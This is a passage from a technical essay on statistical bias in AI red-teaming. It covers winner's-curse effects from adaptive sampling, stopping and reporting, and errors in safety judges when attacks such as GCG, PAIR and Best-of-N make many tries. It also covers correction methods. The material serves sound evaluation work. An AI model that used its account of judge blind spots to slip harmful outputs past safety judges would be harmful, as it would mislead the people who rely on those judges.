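Optimistic sampling makes the estimate too low, and optimistic stopping and optimistic choosing each make it too high, provided the other two decisions do not depend on the payoffs. (In special cases the bias can be zero.) Reversing a rule reverses the bias. In red-teaming, the rules correspond to practices like these:

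| What the red team does | Type of rule | Bias if the other decisions ignore the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the candidates with the highest scores | Optimistic sampling | Too low |
| Retires a candidate once it has succeeded | Reversed sampling | Too high |
| Stops testing a candidate at its first failure | Optimistic stopping | Too high |
| Ends the test once the target looks safe enough | Reversed stopping | Too low |
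| Reports the candidate with the highest average | Optimistic choosing | Too high |

The bandit of Zymet and colleagues, which retires successful instructions, can therefore reverse the usual effect of adaptive sampling.

A real campaign may do several of these things at once. To find the direction of the bias, the theorem uses a quantity that equals $1/N_k$ if the analyst reports arm $k$ and zero otherwise. If raising one of arm $k$'s payoffs can never lower this quantity, the reported average is too high in expectation. If raising a payoff can never increase it, the average is too low in expectation. When neither condition holds, the theorem does not give the direction.

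lil'UCB is an algorithm for finding the best arm, and it samples, stops and chooses adaptively. It samples by a UCB rule, stops when one arm has had a set multiple of the pulls of all the others combined, and reports that arm. Its sampling tends to lower the estimate, while its stopping and choosing tend to raise it. Shin and colleagues prove that the net bias is upward. Suppose lil'UCB would report arm $k$, and raise one of arm $k$'s payoffs:

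1. By any given time, arm $k$ has had at least as many pulls as before, and every other arm has had no more than before.
2. Arm $k$ therefore reaches the stopping threshold no later. Because the number of pulls needed to stop grows with time, it gets there with no more pulls than before.
3. No other arm can overtake it, so the algorithm still reports arm $k$.

A lucky payoff therefore leaves arm $k$ in first place with the same number of pulls or fewer, so there are no extra pulls to average out the luck. The proof holds for any number of arms and any settings of the algorithm. In simulations with three arms, the overestimate was larger when the gaps between arms were wider, because the algorithm stopped sooner. With a fixed number of pulls, as in the previous section, wider gaps made the overestimate smaller.

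Shin and colleagues suspect that any efficient method for finding the best arm will overestimate that arm's mean payoff, since a lucky payoff should let the method finish sooner. By 2019 they had proved this only for lil'UCB and left the question open for other algorithms. They also call the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading, because the paper's result covers only a fixed arm at a fixed time. The criticism is fair, but Nie and colleagues do discuss the winner's curse in the paper and explain why it is compatible with their result.

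### The same candidate, reported or dropped

*On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2020) distinguishes two ways of averaging an estimate's error. Marginal bias is the average error over every way the experiment could have gone, while conditional bias is the average over only the experiments with a particular outcome, such as arm $k$ winning. Readers of a red-teaming report need the conditional bias because they already know which candidate came top.

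The difference is large in the two-candidate example, where the true failure rate is 0.5 throughout and ties for first place again go to candidate 1.

| | Average over all campaigns | When reported as the worst | When passed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.20 |

Candidate 2's estimate is further from the truth when it wins because it can win only if its first run fails, and in one of the three ways it can win, it is run only once.

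Shin and colleagues prove that under lil'UCB, every arm's average is too high when the arm wins and too low when it loses. They prove the same for sequential halving, which splits a fixed budget into rounds, tests the surviving arms equally in each round and then drops the lower-scoring half. Many red teams triage candidates in a similar way. Under sequential halving, each arm's average is too low across all experiments taken together, but too high in those where the arm wins.

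The estimates for dropped candidates also matter for safety. Suppose a team gives each candidate up to ten tries, stops at the first failure and reports failures divided by tries. Every candidate's true failure rate is 10%. About 65% of them fail within ten tries, and their reported rates average 36%. The other 35% don't fail in testing, so the team reports 0% for them. The average over all the candidates is 23.5%, which is too high, but the candidates with no observed failures are less safe than they look. Someone who knows that retrying inflates failure rates could miss this.

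Shin and colleagues give a similar warning about a company that tests prototypes of an online service and discards those whose revenue never crosses a set threshold. This procedure overestimates each prototype's revenue on average, yet the figures for discarded prototypes are too low.

### How many runs lie behind the figure

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*, add a fourth source of bias, which they call rewinding. An analyst rewinds by reporting an arm's average at an earlier moment chosen after seeing the data, such as its peak. If a candidate fails half the time and is run twice, its final average has the correct expected value of 0.5, but the higher of its averages after one run and after two has an expected value of 0.625. A red team would make this error if it quoted "three failures in the first four attempts"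 for a candidate that it went on to run another 20 times.

They also bound the size of the error for an arm picked in advance. The bound uses an effective sample size, $1/\mathbb{E}[1/N_k]$, which gives heavy weight to experiments where the arm had few pulls. Retrying a candidate with a 10% failure rate until it fails takes ten tries on average, but the effective sample size is 3.9. Quoting the average number of tries per candidate can therefore make a campaign's estimates look more reliable than they are.

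The reliability of the reported candidate's estimate depends on how often the campaign ran that candidate. Shin and colleagues prove that an arm's average payoff converges to its true value if its own number of pulls grows without limit, even when the sampler has abandoned other arms after one pull. A large average number of pulls across repeated experiments does not guarantee convergence. In one of their examples, the sampler pulls arm 1 once and abandons it for good if the first payoff is extreme. Arm 1's average number of pulls still grows without limit as the experiment gets longer, but its estimate has a fixed chance of staying badly wrong forever.

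### The rules applied to two campaigns

CART stops after a set number of rounds, 1,000 in most of its benchmark experiments and 3,200 in its agent experiments. Its stopping rule therefore doesn't bias its figures, but its Thompson sampling can. If the chance of failure within a category stayed fixed during a campaign, each category's measured failure rate would tend to be too low. But that chance may well change, because the attacker can write stronger probes as the campaign goes on.

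The top risk score has a different bias. Zhang and colleagues run each probe only once, so extra tests in a weak category add new candidates without changing the top scorer's single score. In the two-candidate example, pursuit reduced the effect of luck on the winner's score because the third run went to an existing candidate. That doesn't happen in CART, where every new probe in a weak category is another chance for a lucky high score.

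Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, describe a campaign much closer to a true bandit, because it reruns fixed scenarios. They replayed 824 recorded trials of a GPT-4o agent on 70 airline customer-service tasks, using different rules for choosing which task to test next. Each task has a fixed impact score, from 1 for a read-only request to 5 for an irreversible action. Their main rule is a form of Thompson sampling that multiplies a sampled failure rate by the impact score. With a budget of 50 trials, it found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a perfectly informed tester could have found, compared with 25% for uniform testing.

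The published cost figures imply that about 44 of those 50 trials ended in failure, compared with about 22 under uniform testing. This difference can arise without luck. In a bandit with a fixed number of rounds, the expected pooled failure rate is the average of the arms' true rates, weighted by how many pulls each arm gets, so an adaptive tester raises it by moving trials to tasks that truly fail more often. A campaign can therefore have a pooled failure rate far above a typical task's while its estimates for individual tasks tend to be too low.

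Maji and Ghose Chowdhury measured how many failures each rule found but not how accurate the estimated rates were, so the downward bias here is inferred from the bandit theorem. The theorem applies most directly to their simpler rules, which treat each task separately. Their main rule also uses each result to update its predictions for similar tasks. This violates Independence of Irrelevant Options, so Nie and colleagues' proof does not cover it.

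They warn that a scenario with few trials is "unexamined" rather than "verified safe". Fifty trials cannot cover all 70 tasks, and a task that fails 30% of the time will pass its first trial 70% of the time, which makes an adaptive rule less likely to choose it again. Even in the full set of recordings, the 24 tasks that never failed may not all be safe, because some tasks have as few as six trials, and a task with a 10% failure rate has a 53% chance of passing six independent trials in a row.

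## Judge errors that survive repetition

More runs reduce errors due to chance, but a judge can also make the same mistake every time. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming tool that reported many successful jailbreaks. When people read the transcripts, they found that most were ordinary refusals, which the scorer had flagged because they quoted the harmful phrase. If the target refuses in those words again, the scorer will flag the refusal again, so reruns would appear to confirm a jailbreak that never happened.

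### Noise and misreading

When a judge scores the same response many times, the scores vary randomly around an average. The gap between that average and the score the response deserves is systematic error. Averaging more scores reduces the random noise but not the systematic error. Averaging over fresh runs of a candidate works slightly better because each run produces a new response, and errors that are too high on some responses and too low on others cancel out. Errors common to the candidate's responses remain, such as those caused by a phrase the target keeps repeating.

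A search that maximises the judge's score selects for both true severity and the judge's systematic errors. In the earlier example of 100 candidates run once each, true severities had a standard deviation of 1, the top score averaged 8.6 and the winner's true severity averaged 4.1. Suppose instead that every candidate has a true severity of 3 and that the judge's systematic errors have a standard deviation of 1. The top score still averages 8.6, and the average over unlimited reruns with the same judge still settles at about 4.1, which is now 1.1 points too high. The judge's scores look the same in both cases. As *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues, answering questions about the judge itself requires either gold labels (trusted verdicts to compare with the judge's) or varied phrasings of its instructions.

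The random part of a judge's error is easy to measure by sending the judge the same case again. In *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), language-model judges changed their verdicts on 4.0% to 8.6% of repeated cases. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, also measured a systematic part. They gave four small judge models transcripts of AI agents and a written safety policy. Identical reruns disagreed 0.7% to 6.8% of the time. They then reworded the policy, and three annotators checked that the meaning stayed the same. Moving the exceptions to the front changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than rerunning did. GPT-5.6-sol, a larger model, showed no such excess. A campaign normally keeps one wording throughout, so errors due to that wording recur however often the judge is rerun.

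A judge can be highly repeatable and still biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on picking the better of two answers. Two of the judges had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 but strongly favoured whichever answer appeared in a particular position.

Taking a majority vote of several judges can even make errors more common. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) models each response as having a probability $q$ of being accepted by one call to a judge. As the number of calls grows, the majority accepts every response with $q$ above one half and rejects every response with $q$ below it. The vote removes noise, but it makes an error that most calls share nearly certain. In public data on mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing one call to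 a randomly chosen judge with a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and distinguishing the two cases would have required knowing which answers were wrong.

### Five hundred tries

Rare failures make systematic error much more damaging. Suppose a target gives a truly harmful response 0.1% of the time. The judge catches every harmful response but also flags 1% of harmless ones. The chance of a flag on any one try is

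$$0.001 + 0.999\times 0.01 = 0.01099$$

After 500 independent tries, the chance of at least one flag is $1-(1-0.01099)^{500}$, or 99.6%. The chance of at least one truly harmful response is $1-0.999^{500}$, or 39%. The judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is $0.001/0.01099$, or about 9%.

The table keeps the same judge and changes only the target.

| True failure rate per try | Judge reports a success within 500 tries | A real failure occurs within 500 tries | Precision of a flag |
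|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| 1% | 100% | 99% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 39% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99.4% | 5% | 1% |
| 0 | 99.3% | 0% | 0% |

The judge's report is nearly the same for a target that fails once in a hundred tries as for one that never fails. Precision also falls sharply as the target gets safer, even though the judge hasn't changed, so a precision figure measured on a weak model can't be used for a strong one.

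Rao, Yu and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics (*Mining or Synthesis?*, 2026). They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker had accepted one answer and rejected another. Human experts then rechecked accepted answers and found that 28% were wrong on problems that needed two attempts, 35% on those that needed three or four, and 49% on those that needed five to eight. Language-model judges rechecking the hardest group found only 13% to 24% wrong, so relying on them instead of human experts would have hidden much of the problem.

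The false-positive rate may be higher than 1%. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, five current language models screened 100 harmless requests under a strict policy and blocked between 9% and 17% of them. Those models were judging requests, so their rates may not apply to judging responses. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), two judges scored the same 12 million responses from one small model, and one flagged 0.3% while the other flagged 4.4%. If both were supposed to apply the same standard, at least one was badly wrong.

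### Human labels in "A Coin Flip for Safety"

Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, compared safety judges with human readers on the outputs of real attacks. They took 100 of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, and put them to four open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They used five attacks:

- Direct prompting sends the request unchanged and samples several responses.
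- GCG, described earlier, refines a string of characters to add to the request.
- GCG-REINFORCE does the same but uses a judge's verdicts to guide the refinement.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request in response to feedback. (The paper lists it among the attacks that ignore judge feedback, although its own description of PAIR includes a judge.)
- Best-of-N makes random changes to the request's characters and tries again, up to 10,000 times.

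An automatic judge, StrongREJECT, screened all the outputs, and people labelled only responses it had flagged as harmful. They rated each from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counted as harmful. The ratings measure willingness to comply, so a response could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired labellers for another 4,272, for a total of 6,642 (the paper gives 6,442 in one place). When the researchers reviewed 90 of the assignments, agreement on whether a response was harmful was 95%.

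The paper reports 1,437 harmful responses, "78%", and 5,205 harmless ones, "22%", but 1,437 is only 22% of the 6,642 total. It also reports that the number of responses falls at each step from rating 1 to rating 5. The three ratings that count as harmful are the least common of the five, so harmful responses can't exceed 60% of the total. The counts must therefore be right and the percentages swapped. This means nearly four in five of the labelled StrongREJECT flags were false, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the sample as "relatively balanced".

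Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges, Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3, on 2,746 of the labelled responses. The sample had equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each attack and target, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a caption. HarmBench's classifier scored 45% on direct prompting of Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on the same attack against a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

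Changing the flagging threshold did not make the judges accurate. On Llama 3.1 8B, the chance that JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one ranged from 0.64 for GCG down to 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE. This is consistent with the idea that optimising against a judge produces responses that judges misclassify, though it covers only one judge and one target. Pooling judges did not help much either. On responses that all the other judges misclassified, three of the judges were right only 17%, 23% and 30% of the time.

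"Coin flip" is too harsh a description of safety judges in general, because the screening had removed every response that StrongREJECT labeled safe, including the plain refusals that make up most of an attack's output and that judges classify easily. A judge identical to StrongREJECT would flag everything left and score exactly 50% on the balanced sample. But flagged responses are the ones that matter for the winner's curse, because a campaign selects its worst failure from them.

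In one of the paper's comparisons, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks, but it dropped to last when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision on that attack's outputs. An attack that makes thousands of tries per request has thousands of chances to get a false flag, as in the 500-try example.

### Is multiplying by precision a sound correction?

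For a single attempt, the rate of flags times the share of flags that are correct gives the rate of correctly flagged failures. This equals the true failure rate if the judge catches every failure, as in the example, where 1.099% times 9.1% is 0.1%. If the judge misses some failures, the result is too low. If it catches only half of the harmful responses and still flags 1% of harmless ones, the product is 0.05%, half the true rate. To correct this, a team would have to divide by the share of failures the judge catches, which it can't estimate from labels on flagged responses alone. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only flagged responses, so their corrected rates leave out whatever StrongREJECT missed. If StrongREJECT missed more under one attack than another, even the corrected ranking could be wrong.

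When an attack gets many tries, the product can be far below the chance of at least one real failure. In the 500-try example, 99.6% times 9.1% is about 9%, yet a real failure occurs 39% of the time. Iyengar proves a formula that explains the gap: the product is the chance that one flagged response, picked at random from those the search found, is real. That is the right figure if the attack outputs a single response that nobody checks, but an attacker who can read all the flagged responses and keep the best one succeeds 39% of the time. The correction therefore lowers best-of-N's score for its false flags without counting real failures among the other flagged responses. This may explain some of its fall to last place, though the published rates don't show how much.

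Precision also varies from request to request, and predictions based on an average can be wrong. Iyengar used average judge error rates to predict how much nine judge calls would improve on one for the science questions. With 64 samples per question, the predicted gain was 10.0 points, but the actual gain was 4.8. Using each question's own error rates gave a prediction of 4.6.

A more general correction starts from a formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give for the expected single-attempt success rate. If $\alpha$ is the true rate, TPR the share of real failures the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless responses it flags, then

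$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reported rate}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

so a team that knows both error rates can solve for the true one:

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\text{reported rate}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops a correction from the same two error rates, with a confidence interval. Unlike precision, the correction accounts for failures the judge misses.

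However, it works badly when failures are rare. In the example, the reported rate is 1.099% and the FPR is 1%, so the estimate depends on a difference of about 0.1 percentage points. If the FPR on this attack's outputs were 0.9% but the team assumed 1%, the estimated failure rate would be about zero. To measure an FPR of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, the team would need human labels on about 10,000 harmless responses.

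The judge's error rates also have to be measured on the target and attack being evaluated. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that both fail 50% of the time, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, their reported failure rates are 46% and 60%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to justify using the same error rates for different models. The problem is harder in an adaptive campaign because the attacker keeps changing the probes, which can change the judge's error rates.

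### A wrong model and unlimited data

The usual defence against the winner's curse is sample splitting, choosing the winner on one part of the data and estimating its value on another. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that this can fail completely when the estimates come from a model that is wrong. They study decisions such as choosing treatments or prices from historical data, but their argument applies to any search that uses a biased scorer.

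In their example, a decision-maker picks a number $t$ between 0 and 1. The true payoff rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak of $y_{\max}$ at $t_0$, then falls in a straight line to 0 at $t=1$. The data contain no noise, and there is an unlimited amount of them, spread evenly over all values of $t$. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin, and least squares gives it the slope

$$\hat\beta=\frac{(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}}{2}$$

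The line always rises, so the search picks $t=1$. With a peak of 10 at $t_0=0.99$, the predicted payoff is 9.95 and the real payoff is 0. The line is still accurate over most of the range, with a root-mean-square error of about 0.58. Splitting the data makes no difference, because each half yields the same line and so the same prediction.

A judge model can fail in a similar way to the fitted line. It can agree with people on almost every ordinary response but be badly wrong on an unusual kind, and a search for high scores will tend to find responses of that kind. The same judge will repeat the mistake when it scores fresh responses, as happened with the second half of the data. This is an inference from another field, but the mathematics applies directly if we treat the judge's long-run average score as the fitted line's prediction.

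Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one. The standard model-based method still estimated employment gains of about 60%. The researchers recommend evaluating from observed outcomes where possible. Red-teamers can do this more easily because a person can read the response that a judge labeled harmful, while nobody can observe how a refugee would have fared in another city.

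### Checking what the search selected

Reading the flagged responses takes little time when flags are rare. In the 500-try example, the judge flags five or six responses on average, and a person who reads them all will find any real failure among them. That person should use the same severity scale as the judge, since a response can be harmful and still not deserve a 9.

Missed failures take far more work to find. If the judge catches only half of the harmful responses, about one unflagged response in 2,000 is harmful, so a sample of a few hundred unflagged responses will probably contain none. Sampling is still worthwhile when misses might be common. The five language models in *Same Attack, Different Judge* let through 11% to 21% of harmful requests.

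A team can estimate a candidate's average severity by combining a few human labels with many judge scores, a method called prediction-powered inference that Stanford AIMS Lab recommends. If the judge's scores on 1,000 fresh responses average 4.0, and people score a random 50 of those responses 1.2 points lower than the judge on average, the corrected estimate is 2.8. The 50 must be a random sample of the responses being averaged, because labeling only the highest-scoring ones would make the judge look more inflated than it is.

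A second judge can reduce the number of flagged responses that need reading, provided it makes different mistakes. In the 500-try example, suppose the second judge also flags 1% of harmless responses and catches every real failure. If its errors are independent of the first judge's, a response that both flag is truly harmful 91% of the time. If it repeats half of the first judge's false flags, that figure falls to 17%. The search should not use the second judge, because rewarding agreement between the two judges will favour the mistakes they share.

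Chouldechova and colleagues' experiments suggest that using a separate model to pick responses isn't enough on its own. The success rate was only modestly lower when another scoring model picked the most promising response than when the final judge did. The two models had the same kind of training on data from the same source, so they may well have had the same blind spots.

Two recent projects checked their judges against people. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) used a second model to verify attack results, and it agreed with a human on 93% of 200 responses, with 10 false positives and 4 false negatives. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) used one judge to build its test cases and another for the final evaluation. People audited equal numbers of reported successes and failures for each judge, and agreed with 94% of the first judge's verdicts and 98% of the second's. Every disagreement was a false success,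 so about 12% of the first judge's audited successes and 4% of the second's were wrong. These figures are much better than those in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, perhaps partly because *Defense-as-Skill* counted an attack as successful only if it had a specific, observable effect.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses for each harmful request instead of stopping at the first. With a precision of 9%, one flag has a 9% chance of being a real failure, and 25 flags have a 91% chance of including at least one. But collecting 25 flags takes about 2,300 tries, so the claim changes from "fails within 500 tries" to "fails within 2,300 tries". If the target never fails, every flag is false, and collecting more doesn't help.

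The stronger version of this advice is to require several failures confirmed by a person. In the example, three confirmed failures would take about 3,000 tries, and someone would have to review about 33 flags to find them. Reporting the number of confirmed failures along with the number of tries shows that the failure is real and how rare it is.

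## Correcting the estimate from the campaign's own records

After a campaign has ended, a red team with no budget for more runs can still use its log to correct the reported score. Several statistical methods can remove some of the effect of luck from that score, but none of them removes the judge's systematic errors.

### Shrinkage with unequal numbers of runs

The shrinkage factor given earlier was for campaigns that run every candidate equally often. An adaptive campaign runs some candidates much more than others, so each needs its own factor. If candidate $k$ has $n_k$ runs, the noise in single scores has variance $\sigma^2$ and true severities have variance $s^2$, the factor is

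$$h_k=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2/n_k}$$

and the corrected estimate is $m+h_k(\bar x_k-m)$, where $m$ is the group mean and $\bar x_k$ the candidate's own average. The team can estimate $\sigma^2$ from candidates that it ran more than once. For $m$ and $s^2$, it should use only each candidate's first score, since pursuit and stopping bias the final averages. The mean of the first scores estimates $m$, and their variance minus $\sigma^2$ estimates $s^2$.

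In the earlier example, the group mean is 3, the noise variance is 4 and the true variance is 1. A candidate that scored 8 on its only run has a shrinkage factor of 0.2 and a corrected estimate of 4.0. A candidate that averaged 6 over four runs has a factor of 0.5 and a corrected estimate of 4.5, so it moves ahead. Shrinkage therefore helps with a problem in greedy campaigns, where a candidate can rank first because of a single lucky run.

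The formula needs no term for how the campaign chose its runs. The probability of the whole log is the probability of each score given the candidate's true severity, multiplied by the probability of each decision given the scores so far. Only the first factor depends on the true severities, so the decisions add no information about them beyond the scores. If the analyst has the right distribution of true severities, the same estimate is correct on average under any rule for sampling, stopping and choosing what to report, as long as the rule used only the recorded scores and chance.

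Shrinkage depends on the distribution assumed for the true effects. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) point out that shrinkage based on a normal distribution removes the winner's curse when the true effects follow that distribution, but not in general. They simulated picking the neighbourhoods with the highest estimated economic mobility, using data from the 50 largest commuting zones in the United States. Shrinkage reduced the bias in the selected neighbourhoods' estimates but didn't eliminate it. In red-teaming, this is a problem when there are a few terrible candidates among many mild ones, as in the case described earlier, because shrinkage then understates the severe failures the campaign was looking for.

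Even when the shape is right, the spread is hard to estimate. With 100 candidates, the variance of the first scores has a standard error of about 0.7, so the team could easily estimate $s^2$ as 0.3 or 1.7 when it is actually 1. The team would then correct a single score of 8.6 to 3.4 or 4.7.

### Weighting by the inverse of the sampling probability

Inverse weighting corrects for adaptive sampling without assuming any distribution of true severities. If the campaign had a 10% chance of running a candidate in some round and the candidate scored 6, that score counts as 60. In the other 90% of cases the round counts as 0, so the average contribution is 6, as it should be. Over $T$ rounds, the estimate is

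$$\hat\mu_k=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_t=k\}\,X_t}{p_t(k)}$$

where $a_t$ is the candidate that the campaign ran in round $t$, $X_t$ is its score and $p_t(k)$ is the probability, just before the round, of running candidate $k$. For a candidate named in advance and a fixed number of rounds, the estimate is unbiased.

It can also be useless. Suppose an ε-greedy campaign has 100 candidates and chooses at random 10% of the time. A candidate that never leads has a 0.1% chance of being run in each round, so over 1,000 rounds it is run once on average, and each score is weighted by 1,000. If it scores 6 every time, its estimate will average 6, but has a 37% chance of being 0, a 37% chance of being 6 and a 26% chance of being 12 or more, which is above the top of the scale.

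A campaign can be designed in advance to limit the weights. *An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) proposes mixing some uniform sampling into any bandit algorithm. If a share $\delta$ of the sampling is uniform across $K$ candidates, each candidate's probability of being chosen is at least $\delta/K$, so no weight exceeds $K/\delta$. With 100 candidates and $\delta$ at 0.2, the largest possible weight is 500, and a fifth of the runs test candidates chosen uniformly at random.

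The log also has to contain the probability that the algorithm assigned to each candidate, which *Inference for Batched Adaptive Experiments* (2025) distinguishes from the share of runs that results. If a candidate had a 30% chance at each of ten runs and got five of them, the weight should use 30%, not 50%. Thompson sampling never calculates this probability, but a team can recover it from the saved counts. Suppose two categories have had one test each, and the model failed the first and passed the second. The first category has a 5/6 probability of getting the next run and the second has 1/6, so their scores would get weights of 1.2 and 6. With more categories, the team can estimate the probabilities by repeating the random draws many times and counting how often each category is chosen.

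Apart from ties, greedy and UCB rules run one candidate with probability 1 and the rest with probability 0, so weighting can't make up for rounds in which a candidate had no chance of being run. Nie and colleagues therefore say that the method isn't readily applicable to such algorithms.

Inverse weighting also does not correct for the choice of what to report. A team that calculates weighted estimates for all its candidates and reports the highest will still overstate it through the winner's curse. The overstatement will probably be larger than with unweighted estimates, because the weighted ones are noisier.

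### Conditional maximum likelihood

Ordinary maximum likelihood looks for the true averages that make the recorded scores most probable. Nie and colleagues' method looks for those that make the scores most probable given that the campaign made exactly the sequence of pulls in its log. Leaving out a term that doesn't affect the answer, it maximises

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{m=1}^{N_k}\log h_{\theta_k}\!\left(X^{(k)}_m\right)-\log Z(\theta)$$

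Here $N_k$ is the number of pulls of arm $k$, $h_{\theta_k}$ is the probability density of its scores if its parameter is $\theta_k$, and $Z(\theta)$ is the probability of the recorded sequence of pulls if the parameters are $\theta$. The first part is the ordinary likelihood, and the second is the correction. Suppose a candidate scored 2 on its first run and the campaign never returned to it. The campaign would have dropped it only after a low score, so the 2 is weaker evidence that the candidate is mild than it would be in a test planned in advance. A higher true average would make the campaign less likely to drop the candidate, which lowers $Z(\theta)$, so the best-fitting average is above 2.

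The analyst has to know the selection rule exactly and assume a form for the distribution of scores. The campaign also has to make its choices partly at random, because a rule with sharp cut-offs makes the maximisation badly behaved. Nie and colleagues therefore add Gumbel noise, a kind of random number that gives a simple formula for the choice, to each arm's index before comparing them. If the indices are $U_1,\dots,U_K$ and the noise has scale $\tau$, the probability of choosing arm $k$ is

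$$\frac{e^{U_k/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{U_i/\tau}}$$

With $\tau$ at 1, an arm with an index of 8 beats one with an index of 7 in 73% of draws. $Z(\theta)$ usually has no formula, so the program approximates its effect by simulating data from the current estimates. The team must add the noise during the campaign, so the procedure can't be used on logs from greedy or UCB campaigns that ran without it. Thompson sampling is already random, and Nie and colleagues extend the method to it.

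They tested it at short horizons, where the original bias is largest. Each test divided 8 or 16 pulls between two arms, or 20 or 40 pulls among five, using lil'UCB, ε-greedy or greedy sampling. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, and the plain averages were 0.25 to 0.37 too low. The correction left between 1.6% and 18% of that bias. The next table compares squared errors, which include both bias and noise.

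| Method | Squared error, as a share of the plain average's |
|---|---|
| Conditional maximum likelihood | 40–99% |
| Held-out data | 101–135% |
| Inverse weighting (ε-greedy only) | 244–399% |

The held-out comparison used two samples per pull, one to steer the sampling and the other to estimate the mean. This removes the bias but leaves half the samples out of the estimate. Inverse weighting is also unbiased, but its estimates were so noisy that they were far worse than the uncorrected ones. Conditional maximum likelihood worked best with a greedy sampler and 1,000 pulls, where it left at most 1% of the bias and reduced the squared error to about 1% of its original value.

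Nie and colleagues built this method to correct the downward bias that pursuing high-scoring arms causes in the estimate for an arm named in advance, so it usually raises estimates. A red team that applied it to its top scorer could make an inflated figure worse, depending on how the team chose which arm to report. The method conditions on the sequence of pulls, so it also accounts for that choice if the sequence alone determines the reported arm. lil'UCB meets this condition because it reports the arm with the most pulls. In that case, the method can lower the winner's estimate as well as raise it.

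A team that reports the candidate with the highest final average doesn't meet the condition. In the earlier example with two candidates and three runs, suppose the campaign ran candidate 1, then candidate 2, then candidate 1 again. If both passed at first, the team reports candidate 1 whatever the result of the third run, because ties go to candidate 1. If both failed at first and candidate 1 then passed, the team reports candidate 2, which has an average of 1 against candidate 1's 0.5. The pull record is the same in both cases, so conditioning on it can't correct for the final choice.

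The team might be able to correct for its choice of what to report by treating that choice as one more pull, since a greedy sampler would next pull the candidate with the highest average. The team would add the same random noise and condition on that pull too. This follows from the form of the likelihood, but Nie and colleagues did not test it.

### Conditional inference on the winner

Andrews and colleagues start from the choice itself. They assume a fixed list of candidates whose averages have roughly normal errors of known size, with the numbers of runs set in advance. The team reports the highest average. Suppose the errors are independent and the runner-up scored $r$. The winner must have scored more than $r$, so its score comes from a normal distribution with the part below $r$ missing. If the winner's score is $x$ and its standard error is $\sigma$, the corrected estimate is the value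 of $\mu$ that makes $x$ the median of this truncated distribution:

$$\frac{1-\Phi\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}{1-\Phi\left(\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}=\frac12$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The estimate is median-unbiased, which means that among campaigns in which this candidate won, it would be too high half the time and too low half the time. Replacing the 1/2 with 0.025 and 0.975 gives the ends of a 95% confidence interval.

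Take a winner that scored 8, with a standard error of 1. Without any correction, its 95% interval would run from 6.0 to 10.0.

| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 | 6.0 to 10.0 |
| 7.5 | 6.9 | 0.5 to 9.8 |
| 7.9 | 1.2 | −29 to 9.0 |

When the runner-up scored 5, the winner would almost certainly have come top without any luck, so the correction barely changes the estimate. When the runner-up scored 7.5, the correction lowers the estimate by about a point. At 7.9, it puts the true severity almost seven standard errors below the winner's score of 8, which is absurd. This happens because the equation requires 8 to be the median of the scores above 7.9, so half of those scores must lie within 0.1 of the cut-off, and a normal distribution thins out that quickly only in its far tail. But two candidates can finish 0.1 apart by coincidence,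 so the narrow gap is poor evidence that either one is mild.

Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, explains the method more simply. The test of whether the winner's true severity is above 6 divides the chance that a candidate of severity 6 would score at least 8, which is 0.023, by the chance that it would score at least as high as the runner-up. The ratio is 0.027 if the runner-up scored 5, which is significant at the 5% level, but 0.34 if the runner-up scored 7.5, which is not. The corrected estimate is the severity at which this ratio equals one half. Sood also notes that the distance from the winner's score to its lower confidence limit depends only on the gap to the runner-up. The length of the list matters only because a longer list tends to produce a closer runner-up.

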